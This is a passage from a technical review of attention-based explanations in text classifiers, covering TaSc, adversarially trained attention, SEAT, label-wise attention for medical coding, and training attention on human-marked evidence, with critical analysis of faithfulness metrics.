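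This gives 50 comparisons for each variant. With Lin-TaSc, the F1 score rose in 16, stayed the same to two decimals in 19 and fell in 15. All 16 gains were on the two datasets with the shortest texts, using encoders other than BERT. The largest was from 0.68 to 0.74. The ordinary model is the special case of TaSc in which every sᵢ is 1, so the gains may come from TaSc's extra capacity.

### Whether the explanations or the models changed

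To test faithfulness, Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text. They ranked the words by attention weight, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight, or by the product of the two. Ranking by attention weight alone gave mixed results. Deleting the top-ranked word changed fewer predictions with Lin-TaSc than without it (7.3 against 8.4 per cent for additive attention, and 4.3 against 5.4 per cent for dot-product attention). When they deleted words until the prediction changed, Lin-TaSc slightly reduced the share of the text they had to delete, from 44 to 39 per cent for additive attention and from 60 to 52 per cent for dot-product attention.

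Ranking by weight times gradient produced much larger gains. This follows from the formula. In the binary classifier above, a small change in αᵢ changes the output score at the rate sᵢ(θ · hᵢ), so the gradient includes the word score that the plain heatmap leaves out. Multiplying by αᵢ gives the position's whole contribution. Averaged over datasets and both kinds of attention, the share of words that had to be deleted changed as follows, in per cent:

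| Encoder | Without TaSc | Lin-TaSc | Feat-TaSc | Conv-TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| GRU | 43 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Feed-forward | 17 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| BERT | 52 | 29 | 29 | 57 |

TaSc barely affected the feed-forward encoder, which does not mix words. That fits the idea that TaSc counteracts mixing. But a model that relies on fewer words would also change its prediction sooner, however good or bad the ranking is.

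Chrysostomou and Aletras also ran integrated gradients on the same models, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. This method averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real text and does not use attention weights as scores. Averaging their results over the 25 combinations of encoder and dataset gives these shares of deleted words, in per cent:

| Attention and ranking | Without TaSc | Lin-TaSc |
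|---|---|---|
| Additive, weight times gradient | 32 | 17 |
| Additive, integrated gradients | 35 | 20 |
| Dot-product, weight times gradient | 41 | 21 |
| Dot-product, integrated gradients | 32 | 22 |

With additive attention, the attention-based and integrated gradients rankings both improved by 15 points. That gain isn't specific to the attention-based explanation, and most likely came from TaSc making the predictions easier to change. With dot-product attention, the attention-based ranking improved by 20 points and integrated gradients by 10. TaSc closed a nine-point gap between them, so about half of the attention-based ranking's improvement does seem to come from a better explanation.

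Their main comparison makes this hard to see. It tests weight times gradient on models with TaSc, but the three other methods on models without it. In that comparison, weight times gradient needs fewer deletions in 40 of 50 cases. When weight times gradient and integrated gradients are applied to the same Lin-TaSc model, weight times gradient does better in 34 cases, ties in 11 and does worse in 5, usually by small margins. It is a good way to rank words in these models, but a reader cannot get this ranking from the attention weights alone.

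### Results on BERT

On BERT, the only transformer that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested, Lin-TaSc and Feat-TaSc cut the share of deleted words from 52 to 29 per cent but lowered the F1 score by an average of 1.0 and 1.4 points respectively. Conv-TaSc lowered it by only 0.3 points but raised the share of deleted words to 57 per cent. The results also depended on the type of attention. On film-review sentences with Lin-TaSc, the attention-based ranking required deleting 22 per cent of the words with additive attention and 55 per cent with dot-product attention. Ranking words by their individual effect on the output required deleting only 35 per cent with dot-product attention.

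These weights come from a single attention layer that the researchers placed on top of BERT. TaSc rescales the vectors that reach this layer, after every layer of BERT has mixed them, and doesn't alter the attention heads inside BERT. In his doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Chrysostomou later combined TaSc with SaLoss, a training objective for transformers. SaLoss uses word-importance scores from TextRank, which links nearby words in a graph and ranks them by their connections. He reports that explanations of large pre-trained models became more faithful, but SaLoss also changes the model, so comparisons with an unmodified transformer have the same problem as those for TaSc.

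## Training attention to withstand small perturbations

Researchers can also change a model's attention through training alone, leaving the normaliser, the encoder and the weighted sum as they are. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) made small, deliberately harmful changes to the attention scores during training. They expected that a model that learned to withstand these changes would predict better and produce clearer heatmaps.

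Researchers proposed this training because they read Jain and Wallace's experiments as evidence that attention is vulnerable to perturbation. But those experiments cast doubt on attention heatmaps mainly because large changes to the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. A model whose predictions barely depend on its attention weights is already highly robust to perturbing them, so robustness alone cannot make attention a good explanation.

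### A step in the worst direction

At each training step, the method computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the attention scores. This gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The method then moves the scores a fixed distance ε in that direction:

perturbed scores = s + ε × g / ‖g‖

Suppose that for "boring predictable film" the gradient is (−0.3, 0.4, 0) and ε is 0.5. The gradient's length is also 0.5, so the perturbation equals the gradient, and the scores change from 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5 to 0.7, 1.0 and −0.5. (This gradient is simplified for easy arithmetic. With softmax, the entries of a real one add up to zero.) The attention weights change from 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 to 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11, so "predictable" replaces "boring" as the top word.

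Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

loss with the original scores + λ × loss with the perturbed scores

Kitada and Iyatomi set λ to 1. For a small step, the second loss is roughly the first plus ε‖g‖, so training penalises the length of the gradient. In a two-class model with softmax attention, each entry of the gradient is

gᵢ = (ŷ − y) × αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ − θ · c)

where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The model can shrink these entries in three ways:

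- It can become more confident in the correct answer, which shrinks the first factor.
- It can put nearly all its attention on one word. The average c then almost equals that word's vector, and the other weights are close to zero.
- It can make every position's vector lead to the same prediction, so that θ · hᵢ hardly varies.

Concentrating the attention makes the heatmap clearer, though not necessarily more faithful. Making the vectors interchangeable leaves the heatmap with almost nothing to explain.

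A model can easily concentrate its attention because the formula doesn't limit the size of the scores. If the model triples the three scores, "boring" gets 76 per cent of the attention, and the step above no longer changes which word gets the most. This may be why Kitada and Iyatomi's model focused strongly on a few words. It may also be why its performance hardly depended on ε, while models trained with perturbed word vectors got worse as ε grew.

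### Perturbing along differences between words

Kitada and Iyatomi call their second version "interpretable". For each word, it computes a vector of the differences between that word's score and every score in the sentence, then rescales the vector to unit length. For "boring", the differences are (0, 0.4, 1.5), which become (0, 0.26, 0.97). The change to the word's score is a weighted sum of these entries, and the method searches for the weights that raise the loss most, within a limit set by ε. They argue that the rescaling amplifies small differences between words and so makes the perturbations more effective.

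The formulas give some reason to doubt this. Suppose the search starts at zero, treats the differences as fixed and takes one gradient step of length ε across the whole sentence. In the example, the weights for "boring" are −0.3 × (0, 0.26, 0.97), and its score changes by −0.3 × (0.26² + 0.97²), or about −0.3. The plain version changes the score by the same amount. This holds for every word, because the squares of the numbers in each rescaled list add up to one.

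An implementation that differs in any of these details could produce a different step. The differences between scores don't add new directions, since a single score can only go up or down. The idea of using differences comes from a method for word vectors, where the difference between two vectors points from one word towards another and restricts the direction of the change.

### Results on ten tasks

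Kitada and Iyatomi trained bidirectional LSTMs on nine of Jain and Wallace's datasets and on MultiNLI, a second large natural language inference dataset. They measured interpretability as the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and the gradient-based importance of the words. Each cell gives the prediction score in per cent (F1 for classification, accuracy for question answering and micro-F1 for inference), followed by this correlation.

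| Task | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | "Interpretable" adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 79.27 / 0.652 | 81.90 / 0.531 | 81.72 / 0.852 | 82.20 / 0.876 |
| Film reviews | 88.77 / 0.788 | 89.79 / 0.628 | 90.00 / 0.819 | 90.21 / 0.861 |
| Newsgroup posts | 95.05 / 0.891 | 96.09 / 0.883 | 96.69 / 0.868 | 96.58 / 0.897 |
| World or business news | 95.27 / 0.822 | 96.08 / 0.792 | 96.12 / 0.835 | 96.19 / 0.891 |
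| Questions on CNN articles | 64.95 / 0.765 | 65.78 / 0.614 | 65.93 / 0.771 | 66.17 / 0.784 |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.90 / 0.714 | 100.00 / 0.592 | 100.00 / 0.807 | 100.00 / 0.821 |
| bAbI, two facts | 45.10 / 0.459 | 80.60 / 0.584 | 82.30 / 0.632 | 85.40 / 0.710 |
| bAbI, three facts | 52.00 / 0.387 | 55.35 / 0.373 | 56.00 / 0.514 | 57.10 / 0.589 |
| SNLI | 78.64 / 0.764 | 79.23 / 0.569 | 79.19 / 0.792 | 79.32 / 0.818 |
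| MultiNLI | 60.26 / 0.541 | 60.97 / 0.547 | 61.17 / 0.626 | 61.34 / 0.668 |

The "interpretable" version had the best prediction score on nine of the ten tasks, including one tie at 100 per cent, and the highest correlation on all ten. In his dissertation, Kitada presents this as an improvement on the trade-off between prediction and interpretability, though he notes that the evidence comes mainly from recurrent networks.

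Most of the gain in prediction seems to come from ordinary regularisation, which almost any noise provides, rather than from adversarial training specifically. Adding random noise to the attention scores beat the ordinary model on all ten tasks and came within half a point of the "interpretable" version of adversarial training on eight. On bAbI questions that need two facts, the ordinary model scored 45.10 per cent, while every method that used perturbations, including those that perturbed word vectors, scored at least 79.50. The ordinary model probably got stuck during training.

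Kitada and Iyatomi also tuned the adversarial models more. They searched for the best ε on validation data, but the ordinary model has no ε to tune. They report one score per model, so differences of half a point could be noise.

### A version that needs no labels

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to compute the loss. Kitada and Iyatomi removed this requirement in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021). The virtual method compares the model's prediction p before the perturbation with its prediction q afterwards, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

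D(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q), summed over the classes

Virtual adversarial training looks for the small step that increases D most and trains the model to reduce D. D is at its minimum of zero at the original scores, so its gradient there is also zero. The method therefore starts with a tiny random step and computes the gradient from there.

In the earlier example, the perturbation raises the probability of a positive review from 0.21 to 0.23. The virtual method can penalise this difference without knowing whether the review is positive, so it can also learn from unlabelled text. However, D is just as small when both predictions are wrong in the same way.

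Kitada reports that the virtual method predicted better than earlier adversarial methods in experiments on six datasets, and that its attention agreed more closely with evidence marked by people. The improvements held when the unlabelled text came from a source other than the target task. However, the comparison with evidence marked by people covered only film reviews, and part of the gain may come from the extra unlabelled text.

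### SEAT

Replacing two words with synonyms can change a classifier's prediction. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, give the example of a BERT model that classified "This film is just plain horrible" as negative with 99.9 per cent confidence. After they replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible", it classified the sentence as positive with 59.2 per cent confidence. Their alternative, "stable and explainable attention" (SEAT), kept the negative label with 98.9 per cent confidence.

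SEAT replaces the ordinary attention weights w with new weights w̃ that must meet three conditions for every text:

- **Close predictions.** The predictions made with w̃ and with w differ by at most γ.
- **Similar top words.** The k words with the largest weights in w̃ and the k in w overlap by at least a share β.
- **Stability.** Adding any change δ of length R or less to w̃ changes the prediction by at most α.

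Hu and colleagues turn these conditions into a single training objective:

difference from the ordinary prediction + λ₁ × largest change in prediction within R + λ₂ × mismatch in the top words

To find the largest change, they repeatedly move δ in the direction that changes the prediction most, pulling it back whenever it gets longer than R. The overlap has no useful gradient because it jumps whenever a word enters or leaves the top k. They therefore replace it with the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, summed over the top k words of w and again over the top k of w̃, then divided by 2k.

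With k = 2, ordinary weights of (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) and new weights of (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) share one of their top two words, so the overlap is one half. The mismatch is (0.08 + 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.28)/4 = 0.16.

The overlap condition keeps SEAT close to the ordinary heatmap. If the ordinary weights highlight words the model did not rely on, the condition pushes the new weights to highlight them too. The condition is also loose on short texts. Hu and colleagues set k to 7, while sentences in their film-review data average 19 words. Two sets of seven words chosen at random from 19 would overlap by 37 per cent on average. After training, the overlap reached 93 per cent on two datasets.

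The stability condition has a more basic problem. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an unlimited R with α equal to zero. In that case no change to the weights could affect the prediction, so the weights would explain nothing about it. By contrast, both Mohankumar and colleagues and Tutek and Šnajder had treated it as a sign of better attention when shuffling the weights changes the prediction. The two aims are compatible only if small changes to the weights have little effect on the prediction and large ones have a big effect.

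The condition also limits changes in the prediction but not in the heatmap. In *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended SEAT to SEAT++ to make the interpretation itself more stable. They report that both SEAT and SEAT++ are more stable than the alternatives they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability differently. An explanation is stable if adding a few more words to the highlighted ones never or rarely changes the prediction. This definition comes closer to testing whether the highlighted words are enough for the decision, but checking it requires running the model on partly masked texts.

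To test the heatmap's stability, the method in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes a range for each attention weight under all perturbations of a given size, then checks whether the top words could change. Suppose the ranges are 0.45 to 0.60 for "boring", 0.30 to 0.46 for "predictable" and 0.12 to 0.15 for "film". The first two ranges overlap, but the weights must add up to one. When "boring" is at its minimum, "predictable" can reach only 1 − 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.43, so "boring" always ranks first. Such a proof rules out harmful perturbations that a search might miss, but a certified heatmap can still be unfaithful.

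### SEAT's six metrics

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT with a simple recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and BERT. As in the TaSc experiments, the attention they modified was a single layer on top of the encoder, not the heads inside BERT. Each of their six metrics except F1 can improve without the heatmap becoming more faithful:

| Metric | What it measures | How it can improve anyway |
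|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Change in the attention weights after a perturbation | The weights are nearly equal on every text |
| Total variation distance | Change in the prediction after a perturbation | The model ignores much of its input |
| F1 | Quality of the predictions | Does not measure the heatmap |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the highlighted words | The model relies on fewer words |
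| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the highlighted words | The prediction rarely changes when words are missing |
| Sensitivity | Smallest change to the highlighted words' vectors that flips the prediction (lower is better) | The model is easier to fool |

SEAT was much more stable than ordinary attention. After a small random change to a word vector, the divergence between the old and new attention weights was at most 0.0000024 for SEAT, compared with 0.002 to 0.060 for ordinary attention. SEAT also had the best comprehensiveness in all 12 combinations of encoder and dataset.

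F1 rose in seven of 12 comparisons with ordinary attention, stayed the same in one and fell in four, by at most 0.8 points. This supports the claim that accuracy barely changes, as the first condition requires. The results are less reassuring for BERT, whose F1 fell on three of the four datasets. Hu and colleagues also used test-set F1 to decide when to stop training, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

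The units are also unclear, because comprehensiveness and total variation distance cannot exceed 1 as Hu and colleagues define them, but the reported values go up to 6.558 and 23.447. If these are percentages, removing SEAT's highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by less than 7 points even in the best case, and by at most half a point for BERT.

### Whether the weights became more faithful

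Kitada and Iyatomi's main evidence for interpretability is that attention weights agree with gradients, but adversarial training can change the gradients as well as the attention. It flattens the loss around each training example. If that makes the gradients less noisy, they may match the attention weights better even if the weights affect the prediction no more than before.

Smoothing the gradients does not always raise the correlation. Kitada and Iyatomi believe that random noise also smooths them, yet it lowered the correlation on eight of the ten tasks. But random noise has no preferred direction, whereas adversarial training directly penalises the steepest one, so the two may smooth the model differently.

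Concentrated attention is another possible explanation. Part of each word's gradient passes through the attention weight at its position. When one weight is close to one, most of that part of the gradient passes through that position, and the word there will often have the largest gradient. Such peaks strongly affect Pearson correlation.

Comparing a model's highlights with human annotations doesn't require gradients, so it avoids the problem with them. But this comparison measures plausibility, so the virtual method's result on film reviews cannot show that its weights are faithful. SEAT's sensitivity score still has the problem because it uses gradients to search for the smallest harmful change.

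Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem because they use only the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues reran both of Kitada and Iyatomi's methods as baselines, which gives 12 comparisons with ordinary attention for each method. For both the plain and "interpretable" versions, comprehensiveness rose in six comparisons and fell in six. Better agreement with gradients did not bring a consistent improvement in comprehensiveness.

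The rerun did not reliably reproduce the gain in prediction either. The plain version had a lower F1 than ordinary attention in eight of 12 comparisons, and the "interpretable" version did in seven. On film-review sentences with a BiLSTM, the "interpretable" version scored 80.1 per cent and ordinary attention 80.9, whereas Kitada and Iyatomi had reported 82.2 and 79.3. These results cast doubt on the original finding but do not refute it, because Hu and colleagues had their own method to promote and may have tuned the baselines less carefully.

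For SEAT itself, the most useful evidence comes from training with only some of its terms. These are the comprehensiveness scores on film-review sentences:

| Terms used | Simple recurrent | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (ordinary attention) | 5.744 | 5.182 | 0.003 |
| Stability only | 5.280 | 2.219 | 0.002 |
| Top-word overlap only | 5.944 | 5.167 | 0.210 |
| Both | 6.016 | 5.435 | 0.497 |

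Hu and colleagues conclude that more stable attention gives a more faithful interpretation. But the stability term alone lowered comprehensiveness with all three encoders, though it improved sufficiency and sensitivity. Comprehensiveness rose only when training also kept the top words close to those of ordinary attention. The scores also compare different models, so even the highest are weak evidence that SEAT's weights are more faithful than ordinary attention weights.

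## A separate attention distribution for each label

A single set of attention weights gives one heatmap per text. That may be enough for a film review with one verdict, but a hospital discharge summary usually needs many labels. Medical coders assign each summary codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. In MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records, a summary has about 16 codes on average. If all 16 share one set of weights, pneumonia and diabetes get the same heatmap. The codes also compete for attention, because the weights add up to one. If the attention were split evenly, the evidence for each code would get about 6 per cent.

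Label-wise attention gives every label its own weights. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a coding model on this principle and called it CAML. The encoder runs once and produces the vectors h₁ to h_T. Each code ℓ then has its own learned query uℓ and its own output vector βℓ:

αℓᵢ = exp(uℓ · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uℓ · hⱼ)

vℓ = Σᵢ αℓᵢhᵢ

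ŷℓ = σ(βℓ · vℓ + bℓ)

Suppose a short note contains the words "infiltrate" (a shadow on a chest X-ray), "metformin" (a diabetes drug) and "stable", with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). With invented queries, the weights are:

| Query | "infiltrate" | "metformin" | "stable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, (1, 0) | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Diabetes, (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| One query for both, (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

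If the output vector for pneumonia is (2, 0) and b is −2, the pneumonia query gives the code a probability of 0.75. The shared query gives it only 0.46, because some of the attention goes to "metformin" instead of the evidence for pneumonia. Training could compensate by raising b, but that would also raise the predicted probability of pneumonia in notes with no infiltrate.

Shared attention weights can still be used to explain each code separately. Multiplying each weight by βℓ · hᵢ shows that "infiltrate" adds 1.7 to the pneumonia score and "metformin" adds nothing. A heatmap of the shared weights alone is the same for every code. Giving each code its own weights produces a separate heatmap for each, but these heatmaps still omit the factor βℓ · hᵢ, as all attention heatmaps do.

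A model can also have several attention distributions that are not tied to labels. In the structured self-attention that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017, each text gets several rows of weights. All the resulting averages feed the same prediction, so a reader has to combine several heatmaps to explain one answer. *Rethinking Self-Attention* (Mrini and colleagues, 2020) applied label attention to parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Kitada lists this work among attempts to make attention more interpretable by changing its structure. Naming a head after a label shows what the head is for, but its weights need the same faithfulness tests as any others.

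### CAML's accuracy and its physician's ratings

Mullenbach and colleagues compared CAML with models that use one vector per document to predict all codes. The convolutional baseline uses max-pooling, which keeps the highest value of each vector entry across the text. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, while macro-F1 averages over codes, so rare codes count as much as common ones.

| Model | All 8,922 codes: micro-F1 / macro-F1 | 50 commonest codes: micro-F1 / macro-F1 |
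|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.272 / 0.011 | 0.533 / 0.477 |
| Recurrent network | 0.417 / 0.038 | 0.549 / 0.484 |
| Convolutional network | 0.419 / 0.042 | 0.625 / 0.576 |
| CAML | 0.539 / 0.088 | 0.614 / 0.532 |
| CAML with code descriptions | 0.529 / 0.086 | 0.633 / 0.576 |

The gain on the full set of codes is large, and extra capacity does not explain it, since CAML has 6.14 million parameters and the convolutional baseline has 9.86 million. The same automatic search tuned both models. The label queries add only 50 parameters per code. The macro-F1 scores are very low, but even a system that was perfect on the 500 most common codes and ignored the rest would score only 0.052.

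The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. CAML replaces max-pooling with attention and also uses thousands of document vectors instead of one, and Mullenbach and colleagues did not test a model with a single shared attention distribution. On the 50 most common codes, plain CAML did slightly worse than the convolutional network. They attribute this to settings carried over from the larger dataset. It may also be because fewer labels compete for attention, since these summaries have only 5.7 codes each on average.

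The last model in the table pulls each code's output vector towards a representation of the code's official description, which is meant to help codes with few training examples. This helped on the small set of codes but not on the full one. Later label-wise models raised accuracy further. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) reports that its model, Read, Attend, and Code, beat the previous best macro-F1 by 18.7 per cent. The model also beat a human-coder baseline, though the coders used what the paper calls a primitive web interface.

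To test the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues took 100 predicted codes and used four methods to extract the most important four-word phrase for each, with five words of context on either side. One physician, who did not know which method had produced which snippet, marked those that adequately explained the code. He rated 46 of CAML's snippets informative and 22 highly informative, compared with 41 and 18 for logistic regression and 36 and 13 for the convolutional network.

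The fourth method found the phrase most similar to the code's official description. It scored 48 and 20, about the same as CAML, without using a prediction model, though it had a small advantage because the comparison left out cases where no phrase resembled the description. The ratings support the claim that CAML's highlights are plausible, within the limits of one rater's opinion. They don't show whether the highlights are faithful, because a text search that cannot explain CAML's predictions scored about as well.

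### Attention that depends on an advertisement's audience

Attention can also vary with known facts about a text. Kitada, Iyatomi and Seki (2019), in *Conversion Prediction Using Multi-task Conditional Attention Networks*, predicted how many conversions, such as purchases or app downloads, an advertisement's text would bring. Their data covered 14,000 Japanese advertisements, each with a genre and a target gender. The model computes ordinary attention weights a, derives a second vector c from the text and these attributes, and multiplies the two entry by entry:

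conditional weights = a ⊙ c

The multiplication by c comes after softmax, so the results need not add up to one, and they can be negative because the formula does not keep c positive. For example, weights of 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12 with c = (0.5, 2, −1) become 0.27, 0.70 and −0.12. A heatmap of these numbers therefore does not show shares of attention.

Conditional attention improved the predictions. It scored 87.1 per cent on NDCG, which measures how well a model ranked the advertisements by conversions, compared with 83.5 for ordinary attention that received the same attributes along with each word. Both models also learned to predict clicks. Without that second task, the gap was wider, 87.1 to 80.4. No campaign appeared in both the training and the test data, so the models could not score well by memorising campaigns.

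The evidence for interpretability is three advertisements, each with heatmaps for different target genders. In one for mobile games, the word for "exclusively" got more weight when the target was men. In one for dieting, "weight loss" got more weight when the target was women. Kitada and colleagues call this a good example of interpretability, but some change is expected because the formula uses the target gender to compute the weights. They hope advertisers will use the highlights to write better copy, but they did not run the simple first test of replacing a highlighted word and checking whether the predicted conversions change.

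### Clinical notes with one shared distribution

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated most of Jain and Wallace's tests on hospital records. Their models use one attention distribution per patient, even for a task with 25 possible conditions. The table gives the AUC of a recurrent model with no attention, with learned attention and with fixed weights, followed by that of a logistic regression on word counts. The researchers computed the fixed weights by applying softmax to the absolute values of the logistic regression's word coefficients.

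| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Fixed weights | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee-surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip-surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Attention raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, a much bigger gain than in most short-text tasks, probably because these records run to thousands of words, most of which are irrelevant. But even with attention, the recurrent model only matched logistic regression, which is far easier to interpret. The fixed weights worked about as well as the learned ones, although the two sets of weights often differed considerably.

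The attention weights also had the usual problems with faithfulness. In the recurrent models, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.24 and 0.49, and most predictions stayed the same when the weights were changed. Jain and colleagues conclude that treating the weights as explanations is unwarranted.

The mixing of words in the encoder looks like a bigger obstacle than the shared attention distribution, and label queries do nothing about that mixing. On the task with 25 conditions, the correlation with the recurrent encoder was 0.24, one of the lowest, which might suggest that separate weights for each label would have helped. But with an encoder that reads each word separately, the same task had the highest correlation of all, 0.89, while still using one shared distribution.

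### Testing the weights behind each code

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tested PLM-ICD, a transformer-based successor to CAML. They replaced its label-wise layer with standard cross-attention, which was more stable in training and still gives each code its own weights. They trained every model from ten random starts and compared the highlighted words with the evidence that professional coders had marked for each code in MDACE, a set of 302 discharge summaries.

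Attention matched the coders' evidence with an F1 score of 36.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 for a method that multiplies each word vector by its gradient. But attention varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points against 1.2 for the gradient method. It often highlighted punctuation and formatting marks, which made up 32 per cent of the tokens in the test summaries but only 6 per cent of the tokens in the coders' evidence.

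In some runs, such marks filled close to half of attention's top five places, and in others almost none. The more places they filled, the less the explanation overlapped with the coders' evidence and the lower its comprehensiveness was. Each run is a different model, but the drop in comprehensiveness is less likely to come from some models' predictions falling more easily in general, because the gradient method's comprehensiveness in the same runs did not correlate with the number of marks it highlighted.

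Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information at these uninformative positions and that the attention layer then collects it from them. The training loss does not penalise the encoder for where it puts the information, so the location can change from run to run. If they are right, a separate query for each code finds the right vector, but the heatmap still highlights the wrong word.

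Their remedy, AttInGrad, multiplies the two kinds of score:

importance of word i for code ℓ = αℓᵢ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂fℓ/∂xᵢ‖

Here xᵢ is the word's vector before the encoder and fℓ is the model's output for the code. A full stop may have a large attention weight, but the product is small if changing the full stop hardly affects the output. With the same model, AttInGrad raised the F1 score from 36.6 to 41.5 per cent and was more faithful than attention alone on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Ignoring the punctuation and formatting marks closed more than half of the gap in F1. But a word with almost no attention still gets almost no importance, so the product cannot restore a word whose evidence has moved elsewhere.

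Combined with training that masks unimportant words, AttInGrad reached 41.9 per cent, about the same as the 42.2 per cent for attention trained on evidence the coders had marked. Edin and colleagues also report better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than that supervised model, but this compares two models and so has the weakness that *Normalized AOPC* describes.

Overlap with MDACE probably understates how sensible the highlights are, because MDACE's coders marked only enough evidence in these summaries to justify each code. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined AttInGrad's highlights for two of the same models. For the better model, the highlights included at least one marked word in roughly 80 per cent of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. When the highlights missed the marked evidence completely, about half of them still meant the same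 thing, such as another mention of the same illness.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, that because MDACE's coders assigned codes from scratch, on average only 37 per cent of the codes for a document overlap with the original ones. On average, 78 per cent of the eight codes PLM-ICD ranks highest match the original labels, but only 55 per cent match MDACE's. Li and colleagues therefore built a new dataset of 150 summaries from more recent records, with about 36 marked passages per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE.

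They also tested whether attention is faithful in CAML, PLM-ICD and a third label-wise model. They removed the most attended words, or kept only those, and measured how far precision fell. Precision over the top five or eight codes combines results for different codes, so the test cannot show whether each heatmap is specific to its code. A test of that would need to show, for example, that removing the words highlighted for pneumonia lowers the probability of pneumonia but leaves that of diabetes roughly unchanged.

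### Evidence chosen by language models

Li and colleagues also gave language models a patient's note and a code and asked them to extract the passages that support the code. Google's Gemini 2 Flash, now several versions old, did best. Its passages agreed with those chosen by medical annotators well enough that Li and colleagues used them as training labels for smaller models. Including a few annotated examples in the prompt improved the agreement further. A prompted language model is therefore a strong competitor to label-wise attention for finding convincing evidence.

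This compares the evidence the two kinds of system provide, not how accurately they assign codes. The language model receives the code and looks for support in the note without seeing how the coding model reached its prediction, so its passages don't explain that prediction. If the coding model had assigned pneumonia because of a formatting mark, the language model could still point to a real infiltrate. That would help a coder checking the bill but mislead an engineer looking for the coding model's mistake.

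## Marking or selecting the evidence words

Researchers can build evidence selection into the classifier instead of having a separate model extract the evidence afterwards. In one approach, people mark the words that justify each label, and training pulls the attention weights towards those marks. In a stricter approach, one part of the model picks a few words and another part makes the prediction from those words alone.

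### Pulling attention towards human marks

Training on marked words adds a second loss to the usual one:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss measures how far the weights are from the marks, and λ sets how much that distance counts. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset for this purpose, with 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five or six per post.

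Let mᵢ be the share of annotators who highlighted word i. A softmax with a temperature τ turns these shares into target weights tᵢ, and the loss compares them with the model's weights αᵢ:

tᵢ = exp(mᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / τ)

attention loss = −Σᵢ tᵢ log αᵢ

Suppose three annotators explain a negative verdict on "boring predictable film". All three highlight "boring", two highlight "predictable" and none highlights "film". With τ = 1, the target weights are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which barely separate the evidence from the rest. With τ = 0.2, they are 0.84, 0.16 and 0.006. Normal posts have no highlights, so their target weights are all equal.

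This loss acts only on the attention weights, like the penalty that Pruthi and colleagues used to produce misleading heatmaps. Better overlap with the marked words therefore shows only that the weights are a plausible explanation.

Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network and BERT, each with and without this supervision. They explained each model separately with its attention weights and with LIME. Lower sufficiency scores are better.

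| Model | Accuracy (%) | Attention's overlap with marks (F1) | Comprehensiveness, attention / LIME | Sufficiency, attention / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary | 62.1 | 0.369 | 0.278 / 0.308 | 0.001 / −0.075 |
| Recurrent, supervised | 62.9 | 0.506 | 0.281 / 0.343 | 0.039 / −0.075 |
| BERT, ordinary | 69.0 | 0.497 | 0.447 / 0.436 | 0.057 / 0.008 |
| BERT, supervised | 69.8 | 0.411 | 0.424 / 0.500 | 0.160 / 0.004 |

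Accuracy rose by 0.8 points in both cases. Plausibility improved in the recurrent network but fell in BERT, which is surprising because BERT was trained on these marks. This may be because Mathew and colleagues chose λ to give the best predictions rather than the best explanations.

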